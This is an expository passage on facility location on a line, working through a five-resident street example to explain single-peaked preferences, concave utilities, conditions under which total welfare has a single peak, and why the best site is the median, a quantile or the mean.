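# Locating a public facility on a line: single-peaked preferences and the peak of total welfare

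## The problem and the terms used

Facility location on a line is a standard problem in welfare economics, optimisation and social choice, the field that studies how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. A planner must place a single public facility, such as a library, along a street. Every resident wants it close to home, but they live in different places. The planner wants the site that does the residents the most good in total. Often the planner has to ask residents where they live, and a resident who sees how the answers will affect the site may have a reason to lie.

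### A street with five residents

The street runs from 0 to 10, and five residents live at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The median home is at 3, the mean is 5, and the midpoint between the two outermost homes is 5.5. The planner may build anywhere on the street, including the empty stretch between 3 and 9. The facility is free to use, and the residents care only about where it is.

Unanimous agreement rules out only the sites below 1 or above 10. If the facility stood at 0, moving it to 1 would help all five residents, but moving it from any site from 1 to 10 would take it farther from at least one of them. A site is Pareto optimal when no other site is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, so every site from 1 to 10 is Pareto optimal. To choose among them, the planner needs a way to weigh one resident's longer walk against another's shorter one.

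### From distance to total welfare

A resident's *utility* is a number that measures how well off the resident is with the facility at a given position. In the simplest version it is minus the distance. If resident *i* has a home at xᵢ and the facility stands at y, then

uᵢ(y) = −|y − xᵢ|.

If the facility is at 5, the resident whose home is at 9 has a utility of −4. *Home* means the position the resident likes best, which may not be where they live. For example, a parent might want the library next to the school.

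The *cost* to a resident is how far utility falls below what it would be with the facility at the resident's home, and it depends on the distance to the facility. If cost equals distance, a facility at 5 has a cost of 4 for the resident at 9. If long walks are disproportionately tiresome, squared distance may describe the resident better, and the cost is then 16. Much of the literature works with costs alone. The survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes the sum of costs as the counterpart of the economist's sum of utilities. Lowering the sum of costs raises the sum of utilities by the same amount.

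*Total welfare* is the sum of all residents' utilities, again as a function of the facility's position:

W(y) = u₁(y) + u₂(y) + … + uₙ(y).

If each person's welfare is the negative of their distance from the facility, total welfare is −(2 + 1 + 0 + 6 + 7) = −16 with the facility at 3 and −(4 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 5) = −18 with it at 5. The site at 3 is better by 2. A *welfare peak* is a position that maximizes total welfare.

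Adding the five numbers makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing for every resident. The economist Hervé Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, treats this as the central assumption of the approach and finds it more convincing in some settings than in others. Anyone can check the distance between a home and a facility, but there is no common scale for how much two people enjoy a cake or a painting.

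Even on a street, measuring welfare by distance assumes that a unit of distance matters equally to every resident, which may be false. Suppose the resident at 10 walks with difficulty, so that each unit of distance reduces their welfare three times as much as it reduces the others'. Total welfare with the facility at 3 then drops from −16 to −30, while at 9 it is −24. The welfare peak moves from 3 to 9, although all the residents live where they did and rank the sites as before.

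Adding a constant to one resident's utility, however, does not change the best site. If the resident at 10 has 100 more units of utility wherever the facility stands, total welfare rises by 100 at every position. Moulin notes that the sum is the only way of combining utilities for which the choice of site does not depend on where each person's zero lies. The planner therefore needs to know how much utility each resident loses with distance, but not who is happier overall.

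Using the sum also reflects a view of fairness that not everyone will share for every facility. A planner could instead make the longest walk as short as possible by building at 5.5, where the residents at 1 and 10 each walk 4.5. A facility at 3 leaves the resident at 10 with a walk of 7. Moulin finds the sum more appealing for a swimming pool or an information booth, since people who live far out have chosen to, and prefers equal access for a post office or a police station, which meets a basic need. For a fire station, there are reasons to favor each approach.

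### Single-peaked and concave

A resident's preferences are *single-peaked* if they rise up to one position and fall after it. The resident at 3 ranks 4 above 5, 5 above 6, and 2 above 1. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) state the condition exactly in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*. If a resident prefers site *a* to site *b*, then *a* is the resident's favourite, or *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the favourite, or they lie on the same side and *a* is closer to it.

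In the second case, single-peakedness places no restriction on how the resident at 3 compares 2 with 5, because home lies between them. If a steep hill separates 2 from 3, this resident may prefer 5 to 2 and still have single-peaked preferences. A narrower model assumes that residents always prefer the nearer of two locations, so this resident must prefer 2 to 5. Chan and colleagues call this special case 1-Euclidean preferences.

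Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, calls a group's preferences single-peaked only if every member's preferences are single-peaked along the same ordering of the alternatives. The order of locations along a street meets this requirement. Candidates for political office may have no such shared ordering, since one voter may order them by economic policy and another by competence.

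A function is *concave* if its slope never increases from left to right, and *strictly concave* if its slope always decreases. Concavity requires numerical utilities, whereas single-peaked preferences require only a ranking. If the utility of the resident at 3 is minus the distance to the facility, its slope is 1 to the left of home and −1 to the right. This utility is concave but not strictly concave, because the slope is constant on each side. If utility is instead minus the squared distance, −(y − 3)², its slope is −2(y − 3), which falls from 4 at position 1 to 0 at home and −4 at position 5, so this utility is strictly concave. With a concave utility, each further step away from home lowers utility by at least as much as the step before.

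Utility can be single-peaked without being concave. Suppose a person's utility is minus the square root of the facility's distance from home. Utility then falls by 1 over the first unit of distance and by only 1 more over the next three, as it might for someone who drives anywhere beyond the corner. The person still prefers a nearer facility, so the preferences are single-peaked. But to the right of home, the slope of utility rises from −0.5 at distance 1 to −0.25 at distance 4, and the slope of a concave function never rises.

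Chan and colleagues report results for "concave cost functions", which include square-root cost. The term can mislead because utility is cost with the sign reversed, so a concave cost is nearly the opposite of a concave utility. Only costs that rise in a straight line with distance fit both descriptions.

### Two things that can have a single peak

"Single-peaked" can describe a resident's preferences or total welfare, and the two properties are easy to confuse. The table gives the total cost to the five residents at five possible sites, under the three kinds of cost introduced above. Total welfare is the negative of total cost.

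| Facility at | Cost = distance | Cost = squared distance | Cost = square root of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 115 | 7.47 |
| 3 | 16 | 90 | 7.51 |
| 5 | 18 | 70 | 9.38 |
| 6 | 19 | 75 | 9.70 |
| 9 | 22 | 150 | 8.92 |

Each resident ranks the five sites the same way in all three columns, by distance from home, but the ranking by total cost changes. Position 3 is better than 5 when cost equals distance, but much worse when cost equals squared distance. In the last column, the total cost rises from 7.47 at position 2 to 9.70 at position 6, then falls to 8.92 at position 9. Total welfare therefore has more than one peak, although every resident has single-peaked preferences. A planner who started at 9 and accepted only small moves that improved the total would stay there and miss the better sites at the other end of the street.

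Whether preferences are single-peaked depends only on how each resident ranks the locations, while a single peak in total welfare also depends on how strongly residents care. Optimisation needs a single peak in total welfare, because it guarantees that a planner who keeps moving the facility in the direction that raises welfare will reach the best location. Voting needs only single-peaked preferences. The *median rule* puts the facility at the middle reported home, with a tie-break fixed in advance for an even number of residents, and it selects 3 in every column. It is also *strategy-proof* for any single-peaked preferences, meaning that no resident can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

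Part of the confusion comes from the case textbooks use most, in which cost equals distance. The majority's favourite site and the welfare peak are then the same place, here 3. Moulin (2002), in *Voting and Social Choice*, calls this coincidence remarkable and attributes it to the assumption that cost equals distance. The median is the majority's choice for all single-peaked preferences, but it may not be the welfare peak. Moulin also notes that the ranking of sites by majority vote is single-peaked, which adds to the confusion. Five residents of a street can therefore have single-peaked preferences, and so can their majority, while total welfare has several local maxima.

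One reason to leave out strength of feeling, Moulin argues, is that if it decided the outcome, a few fanatics would outweigh a quiet majority, and people pretending to be fanatics would outweigh honest ones. But a planner who knows only the rankings cannot tell whether putting the facility at 3 or 5 would do the residents more good.

### Where the problem comes from

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, in a study of committees that vote on motions two at a time. Black looked for the motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority, and found it at the median of the members' favourites. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists the legal school-leaving age among the cases to which the analysis applies, and stresses that the result depends only on how the members' preference curves order the motions, not on the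 shape of the curves. Black assumes that members vote according to their real judgement, and so does not study lying. Vlek nevertheless lists as a consequence of the paper that no voter or group of voters could get a better result by voting differently, and *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with first showing that the median rule is strategy-proof.

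Lying became a central concern in the 1970s, when Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more candidates and no restriction on voters' preferences, the only strategy-proof rule that allows every candidate to win is dictatorship, in which one fixed voter decides. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, tried to avoid this result by restricting preferences to single-peaked ones and letting each person report only a favourite position. He showed that many reasonable rules are strategy-proof under those conditions, and that all of them are variants of the median.

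Economists of that tradition judged a rule by properties that it either has or lacks, such as Pareto optimality. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, two computer scientists whose work first circulated in November 2008, wanted to know how far a strategy-proof rule falls short of the best possible site. In their model, a grocery store or public library is to be placed on a street, and each resident's cost is the distance to it. They also ruled out payments. In theory, a planner can often get residents to report honestly by charging them according to the effect of their reports, but ethics or the law prevents payments in some settings, such as political decisions and organ donation.

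Their question started a line of research that is still active. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) studies the case where one facility already exists. Its bibliography includes work on facilities that residents want far away and on building bridges between regions.

### Scales that are not streets

The definitions apply to any scale on which each person has a favourite point, not just a street. The University of Edinburgh lecture *(Approximate) Mechanism Design on Restricted Domains* (2026) introduces single-peaked preferences with a thermostat. Someone whose ideal is 20 degrees will presumably prefer 25 to 30, and 15 to 10. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the example of the national income tax rate, on a scale from 0% to 50%, and Moulin uses the drinking age and the length of a patent.

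The ranking usually carries over to scales such as temperature or the tax rate, but the loss is harder to determine. Five degrees too cold may be much worse than five degrees too warm, so distance from the ideal no longer determines the loss. And while a planner can measure the walk from a house to a library, there is no comparable way to measure what a citizen loses when the tax rate is five points from the one that citizen favours. Citizens' rankings are enough for a vote on the tax rate, but showing that one rate maximises total welfare also requires their losses, in units that can be compared between citizens.

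## Checking that total welfare has a single peak

Of the three kinds of cost tried on the five-resident street, only the square root of distance gave total welfare more than one peak. Under the other two, each step the facility moves away from a resident's home adds at least as much to that resident's cost as the step before. Whenever this holds for every resident, total welfare has a single peak, however many residents there are and wherever they live.

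### From convex costs to a single peak

A resident at distance d from the facility loses welfare c(d). We assume that c is non-decreasing and *convex*, meaning that its slope never decreases. Both c(d) = d and c(d) = d² satisfy these assumptions.

The proof uses an equivalent definition of concavity. Between any two positions, the graph of a concave function lies on or above the straight line that joins its values there. In symbols, f is concave if, for all positions y and z and every t between 0 and 1,

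f(ty + (1 − t)z) ≥ t f(y) + (1 − t) f(z).

For a convex function the inequality points the other way.

The first step is to show that each resident's utility is concave in the facility's position. Take a resident with a home at x and a site m = ty + (1 − t)z somewhere between y and z. The distance from x to m is at most the same mixture of the other two distances:

|m − x| ≤ t|y − x| + (1 − t)|z − x|.

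Because c never decreases, the cost at m is at most the cost of the distance on the right-hand side. That cost is at most t times the cost at y plus (1 − t) times the cost at z, because c is convex. Utility is minus cost, so the inequality reverses and utility is concave.

The proof needs the loss from distance to be both convex and non-decreasing. A resident who wants the library near but not next door might have utility −(d − 1)² at distance d from home. The loss (d − 1)² is convex in distance, but it falls over the first unit, so this resident's utility has two peaks, one on each side of the house. The loss need not be symmetric. A resident who minds distance more in the uphill direction still has a concave utility, provided the loss is convex and non-decreasing in each direction.

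The second step is to add up the residents' utilities. Each utility satisfies the inequality that defines concavity, so their sum, total welfare, does too. The slopes also show this. When cost equals distance, each resident whose home is to the right of the facility adds 1 to the slope of total welfare, and each resident whose home is to the left subtracts 1. On the five-resident street, the slope falls from 5 below position 1 to 3 between 1 and 2, 1 between 2 and 3, −1 between 3 and 9, −3 between 9 and 10, and −5 beyond 10. Giving some residents more weight than others changes these slopes, but total welfare remains concave because a positive multiple of a concave function is concave.

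We still need to show that a concave function W that reaches its maximum has only one peak. Let y* be a position where W is greatest, and take two positions a and b with a < b < y*. Because W is concave and b lies between a and y*, W(b) is at least a weighted average of W(a) and W(y*), with positive weight on each. This average is greater than W(a) unless W(a) is already the maximum, in which case the two are equal. So W increases until it reaches its maximum, and by the same argument it decreases once it has passed it. If two positions share the maximum, so does every position between them. The maximum is therefore reached either at a single point or on one unbroken interval, and there is no lower peak where a planner could get stuck.

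Total welfare always has a peak between the outermost homes, because a site beyond them is never better for anyone than whichever of those two homes is nearer the site. Concavity alone would not guarantee a peak, since a concave function on an endless line can rise forever. Because sites beyond the outermost homes can be ignored, costs have to be convex only over the distances that can arise between those homes. On the five-resident street, cost can behave in any way beyond a distance of 9, as long as it does not fall.

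### One best site or a stretch of equally good ones

The welfare peak is unique if every resident's utility is concave and at least one resident's is strictly concave. Suppose two different sites both gave the maximum total. At the midpoint between them, every resident would have at least the average of their utilities at the two sites, and a resident with strictly concave utility would have more than that average. The total at the midpoint would then exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

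If the resident at 10 moves away, the remaining homes are at 1, 2, 3 and 9. When each resident's cost equals distance, total cost is 9 at every position from 2 to 3. If the cost to the resident at 2 is squared distance instead, total cost is still 9 at positions 2 and 3, but it falls to 8.75 at 2.5, which is now the only welfare peak.

Total welfare can have a unique peak even if no resident's utility is strictly concave. When utility falls one-for-one with distance, the full street of five has a unique peak at 3, because the slope of total welfare jumps there from 1 to −1. With an even number of residents, equally many live on each side of any site between the two middle homes, so the slope there is 0 and the top is flat unless those two homes coincide.

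An odd number of residents does not guarantee a unique peak if some mind distance more than others. If each unit of distance reduces the welfare of the resident at 10 twice as much as it does the others', the total welfare loss is smallest, at 23, at every site from 3 to 9. The planner can then choose among these sites by another criterion, such as keeping the longest walk as short as possible, without reducing total welfare. The peak can also be flat if residents don't mind short walks. When all five residents ignore the first unit of distance and lose one unit of welfare for each further unit, every site from 3 to 4 gives the smallest total loss, 12.

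### Single-peaked residents, two-peaked total

Single-peaked preferences can also produce several peaks in total welfare with utility functions other than square-root cost. Suppose one resident lives at 0 and another at 10, and each has utility 1/(1 + d) when the facility is at distance d. Total welfare is 1 + 1/11, or about 1.09, with the facility at either home, and 1/6 + 1/6, or about 0.33, halfway between. A compromise site gives both residents little utility because utility falls by half within the first unit of distance.

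Both homes remain peaks even when they are closer together. Utility falls at a rate of 1 per unit of distance at a resident's home and more slowly at every greater distance, so with a small step away from one home, the resident there loses more utility than the other gains. Adding residents at one end also has little effect. At distance 10 the slope is only 1/121, so position 10 remains a local peak until more than 121 residents live at 0 for each one at 10. Square-root cost is worse because its slope is infinite at distance zero, which makes each of the five homes on the street a local peak.

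The peaks of the total need not be at anyone's home. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, study an official who must choose a reward without knowing which type of person will receive it, and whose expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities for the separate types. They give an example with two single-peaked functions on the stretch from −2 to 2:

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
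|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Second function | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The first function peaks at 2 and the second at −2, but their average peaks at −1 and 1 because each function's steepness varies. From left to right, the first rises by 3, 1, 3 and 1 while the second falls by 1, 3, 1 and 3, so their average alternately rises and falls.

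### Bell-shaped utilities

Total welfare has a single peak if residents' utilities are concave, but it can also have one when they are not. Suppose two residents each have utility exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from their home to the facility. This bell-shaped curve is concave within 1 unit of home and convex beyond that. Total welfare then has a single peak exactly when the two homes are at most 2 units apart.

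Statisticians know this as a result about mixing two normal distributions. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace it to a 1904 work by Helguerro and use it to question the textbook claim that the combined distribution of men's and women's heights has two peaks. The average heights of young American men and women differ by 5.2 inches, but a second peak would require a gap of about 6.1 inches.

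Their proof uses the midpoint between the two homes, where total welfare has zero slope by symmetry. If the homes are more than 2 apart, the midpoint is more than 1 from each, so both curves are convex there and the total has a dip. If the homes are less than 2 apart, both curves are concave there and the total has a peak. The proof also relies on the fact that the sum of two such curves never has more than two peaks.

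A direct calculation avoids relying on that fact. Place the homes at −a and a. For a site y between 0 and a, total welfare is rising exactly when

ln[(a + y)/(a − y)] < 2ay.

The left-hand side is greater than 2y/a. If a is at most 1, then 2y/a is at least 2ay, so the inequality never holds and total welfare falls steadily from the midpoint to the home at a. If a is greater than 1, the inequality holds for small y, so the midpoint is a local minimum. With homes 2 apart, total welfare is 1.21 at the midpoint and 1.14 at either home. With homes 3 apart, it is 0.65 at the midpoint and 1.01 at either home.

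The limit of 2 also guarantees a single peak when the two homes count unequally. For particular unequal weights, the homes can be farther apart and total welfare still has a single peak. With a 60–40 split, according to Schilling and colleagues, a second peak appears only when the homes are more than about 2.44 apart.

### Relabelling the street

Utilities that are not concave in position can still produce a single peak if they become concave when the planner measures the street differently. Suppose a hill makes the stretch from 5 to 6 a five-minute walk, every other unit takes one minute, and a resident's utility falls by 1 for each minute of walking to the facility. As the facility moves right from position 3, the utility of the resident there falls by 1 per unit, then by 5 per unit on the hill, then by 1 per unit again. The slope rises from −5 to −1 beyond the hill, so utility is not concave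 in position. But if the planner labels each site by its walking time from the start of the street, walking time equals distance for everybody, and each utility is concave. The only best site is 3, where total walking time is 24 minutes, compared with 26 at 5, 31 at 6 and 34 at 9.

Relabelling keeps the sites in the same order, so it doesn't change the number of peaks. If the same relabelling makes every resident's utility strictly concave, total welfare is also strictly concave under the new labels, and so has a single peak under the old ones. Hart (2017), in *Single-Peakedness and Strict Concavity*, proved that if total welfare has a single peak for every choice of weights on the residents' utilities, then some relabelling makes all of those utilities strictly concave.

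The theorem is about a finite set of functions h₁, …, hₙ on the line whose slopes and curvatures (the rates at which the slopes change) vary continuously. Hart calls such a function single-peaked if its slope is zero somewhere and its curvature is negative wherever its slope is zero. It can have only one peak, because between two peaks there would be a low point, where the slope is zero and the curvature is not negative. A weighted average of the functions is q₁h₁ + … + qₙhₙ, where the weights q₁, …, qₙ are at least zero and add up to 1. With equal weights, this average is total welfare divided by the number of residents.

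By Hart's theorem, every weighted average of the functions is single-peaked if and only if one smooth, strictly increasing relabelling of the line makes them all strictly concave functions that reach a maximum.

In the statement, "strictly concave" has to mean that curvature is negative at every point, which excludes −y⁴, whose curvature is zero at its peak. For bell-shaped utilities, the new labels can fill only a finite interval, not the whole line as Hart allows. A strictly concave function with a maximum falls without limit in both directions on the whole line, but a bell curve never drops below zero.

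One direction of the proof is short. If all the functions are strictly concave under the new labels, every weighted average of them is too, and therefore has a single peak. That peak is still the only one under the old labels.

For the other direction, let φ(x) be the new label of position x, and let gᵢ be the i-th utility as a function of the new label, so that gᵢ(φ(x)) = hᵢ(x). Differentiating twice gives

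gᵢ″(φ(x)) = [hᵢ″(x)φ′(x) − hᵢ′(x)φ″(x)] / φ′(x)³.

Since φ′ is positive, this is negative exactly when

hᵢ″(x) < λ(x) · hᵢ′(x), where λ(x) = φ″(x)/φ′(x).

So it is enough to find, at each position x, one number λ(x) that satisfies this inequality for all the residents at once.

For a fixed x, each resident can be drawn as a point in a plane, with the slope of that resident's utility on the horizontal axis and its curvature on the vertical axis. The weighted averages of these points fill the smallest convex polygon that contains them. By assumption, any average with zero slope has negative curvature, so the polygon never touches the vertical half-line that runs upward from the origin. Some non-vertical line through the origin therefore has the whole polygon strictly below it, and the line's slope is the required λ(x).

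Integrating λ gives the relabelling:

φ′(x) = exp(∫₀ˣ λ(z) dz),

and φ is the integral of φ′. The exponential is always positive, so the new labels keep the sites in order. Hart leaves out one small step, which is that λ must vary continuously with x. It can be chosen to do so. A value that works at x also works at nearby positions, and any average of two values that work at a position works there as well, so the planner can blend local choices into a continuous one.

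In the two-peaked example in the table, no relabelling makes both functions concave. The first function rises by 1 between −1 and 0 and by 3 between 0 and 1, so it becomes concave only if the new labels make the second interval at least three times as long as the first. The second function becomes concave only if the second interval is at most a third as long as the first. Relabelling can correct for a hill that slows all residents equally, but no single set of labels can correct for two residents who find different stretches of the street hard going.

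Hart and colleagues also give a pair of functions, −(x³ − 1)² and −x⁶, that do become concave after a relabelling. The first is not concave in x, because its value at x = 1/2 is −49/64, which is below −1/2, the average of its values at 0 and 1. With the new label y = x³, the two functions become −(y − 1)² and −y², which are ordinary squared-distance utilities. An average that gives weight α to the first function has its only peak at x = the cube root of α. Hart's later theorem does not quite cover this pair, because both slopes and both curvatures are zero at x = 0.

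### Comparing residents two at a time

The inequality in Hart's proof gives a test that compares only two residents at a time and does not require finding the relabelling. At a given site, utility rises to the right for residents whose homes lie that way and falls for those whose homes lie to the left. Dividing the inequality by the slope h′ shows that λ must be greater than h″/h′ for every rising utility and less than h″/h′ for every falling one. A suitable λ exists exactly when every rising utility has a smaller ratio than every falling one and every utility with zero slope at the site has negative curvature.

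The same ratio, written −h″/h′, is the standard measure in economics of risk aversion, or how strongly a person dislikes gambles. Choi and Smith (2017), in *Ordinal aggregation results via Karlin's variation diminishing property*, use it to study sums of *quasi-concave* functions, which on a line may rise and then fall, with flat stretches allowed. They show that a weighted sum of such functions is quasi-concave if the rising part of each is more risk-averse than any falling part. For smooth utilities, this is Hart's comparison with the sign reversed. Concave utilities always meet this condition, because −h″/h′ is zero or positive while utility rises and zero or negative while it falls.

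Quah and Strulovici (2012) had earlier solved a closely related problem in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*. A function has the single-crossing property if it stays nonnegative once it reaches zero and stays positive once it becomes positive. If a resident's utility is single-peaked, the negative of its slope has this property, because it is negative before the resident's home and positive after it. Asking when single-peaked utilities add up to a single-peaked total therefore amounts to asking when single-crossing functions add up to a single-crossing function.

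A resident's pull is the steepness of that resident's utility at the facility's position. The condition, *signed-ratio monotonicity*, requires that as the facility moves right between two residents' homes, the pull of the resident on the right divided by the pull of the resident on the left never increases.

To see why, suppose the ratio is 2 at some site. If the planner counts the resident on the left twice, the two pulls cancel and the total has zero slope. If the ratio then rose above 2 farther along, the pull of the resident on the right would be stronger and the total would start to climb again, which a single-peaked total cannot do after levelling off. If the ratio never increases, the total cannot start to climb again once it has stopped rising, whatever the weights. Quah and Strulovici prove that checking every pair is enough for any number of functions, and that it is necessary for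 the result to hold for all weights. When the utilities are smooth, the rate of change of the logarithm of the ratio is h″/h′ for the resident on the right minus h″/h′ for the resident on the left. Requiring the ratio never to increase is therefore Hart's comparison with "at most" in place of "less than".

The table applies this test to the utilities discussed so far, assuming that all residents have the same one.

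| Utility at distance d | Pull at distance d | Right pull ÷ left pull as the facility moves right | Single peak for all weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d | 1 | stays at 1 | yes, but the top may be flat |
| −d² | 2d | falls | yes |
| −√d | 1/(2√d) | rises | no |
| 1/(1 + d) | 1/(1 + d)² | rises | no |
| exp(−d²/2) | d·exp(−d²/2) | falls if the homes are at most 2 apart, otherwise rises around the midpoint | only if no two homes are more than 2 apart |

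With homes at 0 and 10 and utility 1/(1 + d), the ratio rises from 1/121 to 121. For bell curves with homes exactly 2 apart, the ratio has zero slope at the midpoint but never rises. Quah and Strulovici's condition allows this case, but Hart's does not, because the curvature of total welfare is zero at its peak.

The planner must also check that each resident's utility is single-peaked, because comparing pairs of residents cannot establish this. If everyone lived at the same address and shared the same two-peaked utility, one resident's utility would never rise while another's fell, so every pair would pass. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, point out that Quah and Strulovici's statement of their theorem omits the corresponding requirement, apparently by mistake. They also explain why the concept of risk aversion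 applies to a problem without gambles. Pratt's 1964 theorem, which gives conditions for one person to be less risk-averse than another, rests on comparing ratios of utility differences, and they show that it amounts to signed-ratio monotonicity applied to those differences.

All these tests cover every possible set of weights, which is more than a planner needs when the weights are known. For example, if bell-curve residents live at 0, 1.5 and 3, the outer pair fails because their homes are 3 apart. But when the three residents are counted equally, total welfare has a single peak of 1.65 at 1.5, compared with 1.34 at either end, because the middle resident fills the dip between the other two. Passing for all weights is most valuable when the planner does not yet know how many people live at each address. When the number of residents is fixed and their weights are equal, failing the test only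 means that the planner has to examine the total itself.

### What to ask about travel costs

In practice, a planner can begin with the simplest condition and go on to the harder tests only if it fails.

1. Does any resident dislike having the facility too close? Noise or traffic can give one person two favourite sites, and the argument then fails at its first step.
2. Does each extra unit of distance cost at least as much as the one before, up to the greatest distance that can arise between the outermost homes? If so for everyone, total welfare has a single peak.
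3. Do people stop coming beyond a certain distance? Their cost then stops growing and is no longer convex. If the five residents mind distance in proportion up to 3 units and give up after that, total cost is 8 with the facility at 2, 15 at 6 and 10 at 9. A flat bus fare or the bother of starting a car can have a similar effect, since the first stretch costs a lot and the rest little.
4. If costs are uneven along the street, is the cause the same for everyone? For a shared hill or a slow crossing, measure the street in minutes and ask the second question again.
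5. If not, does the ratio of pulls ever rise for some pair of residents? If it does, the planner should calculate the total along the whole street before trusting any one peak.
6. Does at least one resident have a strictly convex cost? When all the others have convex costs, the best site is then unique.

The answers must describe how much residents lose, which we cannot infer from their choices between sites. Any strictly increasing rescaling of a resident's utility leaves their choices and votes unchanged, but it can change the number of peaks in total welfare.

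When the five residents have utility −d², total welfare has a single peak at 5. Replacing each utility u by exp(u/2) turns −d² into the bell curve exp(−d²/2) without changing any resident's ranking of the sites. The total is then about 2.21 at position 2, 0.15 at position 5, 0.02 at position 6 and 1.76 at position 9.5. It now has two peaks, and position 5, previously the best site, is one of the poor ones.

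Multiplying a resident's utility by a positive number can move the peak of total welfare, but it leaves a concave utility concave. An increasing, concave rescaling also preserves concavity. For example, going from −d to −d² moves the peak from 3 to 5 without creating a second one. Rescalings such as the exponential can create a second peak because they compress large losses, so the utility of a resident who is already far away barely falls when the facility moves farther off.

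Rescaling in the other direction can nearly always make a single resident's utility concave, as the proof requires. Connell and Rasmusen (2012), in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, show that a strictly increasing rescaling can make a function strictly concave if and only if the function is strictly quasi-concave, except perhaps for a flat top, and meets a regularity condition. But rescaling every resident's utility this way changes the total, and the new total's single peak may be far from the site that does the residents the most good. Relabelling the street avoids this problem because it changes the names of the sites without changing any resident's utility at any site.

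## Working out where the peak lies

Once a planner knows that total welfare has a single peak, finding it comes down to asking what a small move of the facility would do. Suppose the facility stands at y and shifts a short distance h to the right. A resident whose home x lies to the right gains about c′(x − y)·h, where c′ is the slope of the cost function c. A resident whose home lies to the left loses about c′(y − x)·h. At the peak the gains and losses cancel:

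Σ c′(xᵢ − y) over homes to the right = Σ c′(y − xᵢ) over homes to the left.

This is the *balance condition*. Each term is one resident's pull, the steepness of that resident's utility at the facility's position, so the total pull to the right must equal the total pull to the left. If all utilities are concave, any site that satisfies the condition is a peak. Without concavity, the pulls can also balance at a local minimum of total welfare. This happens at the midpoint between two residents at 0 and 10 if each has utility 1/(1 + d) at distance d from the facility.

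There is always a peak between the outermost homes, because no pull points outward beyond them. If cost rises with every step away from home, no peak lies outside that range.

The peak can be exactly at an outermost home if the resident there still pulls on the facility when it is very close. With squared distance, a resident's pull shrinks to zero as the facility reaches their home, so the other residents always draw it inward unless everyone has the same address. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025) point out in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* that this holds when cost is distance raised to any power above 1. When cost equals distance, each resident's pull is 1 however near the facility is. If three of the five residents lived at point 1, they would outweigh the other two and the peak would be at that point.

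### Utilities with a kink

When a resident's utility falls one-for-one with the facility's distance from home, it has a kink, or sudden change of slope, at home. The planner therefore has to check small moves in both directions. A site is a peak if neither move raises total welfare.

In *Subgradients*, a set of lecture slides on optimisation, Tibshirani states this as one condition. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Where the graph is smooth, there is only one subgradient, but at the kink of the absolute value function, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. The subgradients of a sum are the sums of the subgradients of its terms, and a site minimises total cost exactly when zero is a subgradient of total cost at that site.

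On the five-resident street, the subgradients of total cost at 3 range from −1 to 1. This range includes zero, so 3 is a peak of total welfare. At 2 they range from −3 to −1, so moving the facility right from there lowers total cost.

A kink in a resident's cost at their own location can keep the peak there even when cost is not linear. Suppose the cost of distance d is d + a·d², where the second term represents growing fatigue. At 3, the linear parts of the other four residents' pulls cancel, and the squared parts leave a net pull of 20a to the right. The resident at 3 resists with a pull of 1, so the peak stays at 3 until a exceeds 0.05. For larger a, it lies at 5 − 1/(10a), which is 4 when a is 0.1 and approaches 5 as a grows.

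### Linear costs: the median and other quantiles

If each resident's loss of welfare equals their distance from the facility, a small move helps or hurts every resident by the same amount. The balance condition then requires as many residents to the right of the facility as to the left, so total welfare peaks at the median.

Some residents may count more than others, perhaps because they visit more often. The peak is then the *weighted median*, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. In the earlier example of a resident at 10 who walks with difficulty, the weights are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Half of the total is 3.5, and the running total from the left first passes it at 9, so the peak moved there.

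A step to the right may also cost more or less than a step to the left. A hill alone does not have this effect, because anyone who walks up to a library also walks back down. But suppose the facility is a recycling depot on a street that rises to the right. Residents carry heavy bags there and come home empty-handed, so a unit of distance might cost 3 for those who live below the depot and 1 for those who live above it. If r is the cost per unit for residents to the left of the facility and l the cost for those to the right, balance requires

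r × (number on the left) = l × (number on the right),

so the share of residents on the left should be l/(l + r). Here that is a quarter. With five residents, the peak is the second home, at 2, where the total cost is 19, compared with 20 at position 1 and 22 at position 3.

A position with a given share of the residents to its left is a *quantile*, and the median is the quantile with half the residents to its left. Statisticians use the same calculation to summarise data. Koenker and Hallock (2001) explain in *Quantile Regression* that the median minimises the sum of absolute errors, while other quantiles minimise a sum that weights errors on the two sides differently. In *Quantile regression 40 years on*, Koenker (2017) traces the idea back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

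Quantiles suit scales such as temperature, where people may mind an error in one direction more than the same error in the other. Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, use the example of students who share an air conditioner. If each student minds being a degree too cold twice as much as being a degree too warm, the best setting is one that two thirds of the class find warm enough.

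### Squared costs: the mean

If each resident's welfare loss is the squared distance to the facility, a resident at distance d has a pull of 2d. The pulls now balance only at the mean, where the distances to the homes on the left and the distances to the homes on the right have the same total. Here the mean is 5. The residents at 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 3 and 2 away, and those at 9 and 10 are 4 and 5 away, so each side adds up to 9.

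Feldman and Wilf prove a similar condition for a road network that branches but has no loops. At the best site, the total distance to the homes along any one branch is no more than the total distance to all the other homes.

Total squared distance on the five-resident street is

Σ(y − xᵢ)² = 70 + 5(y − 5)².

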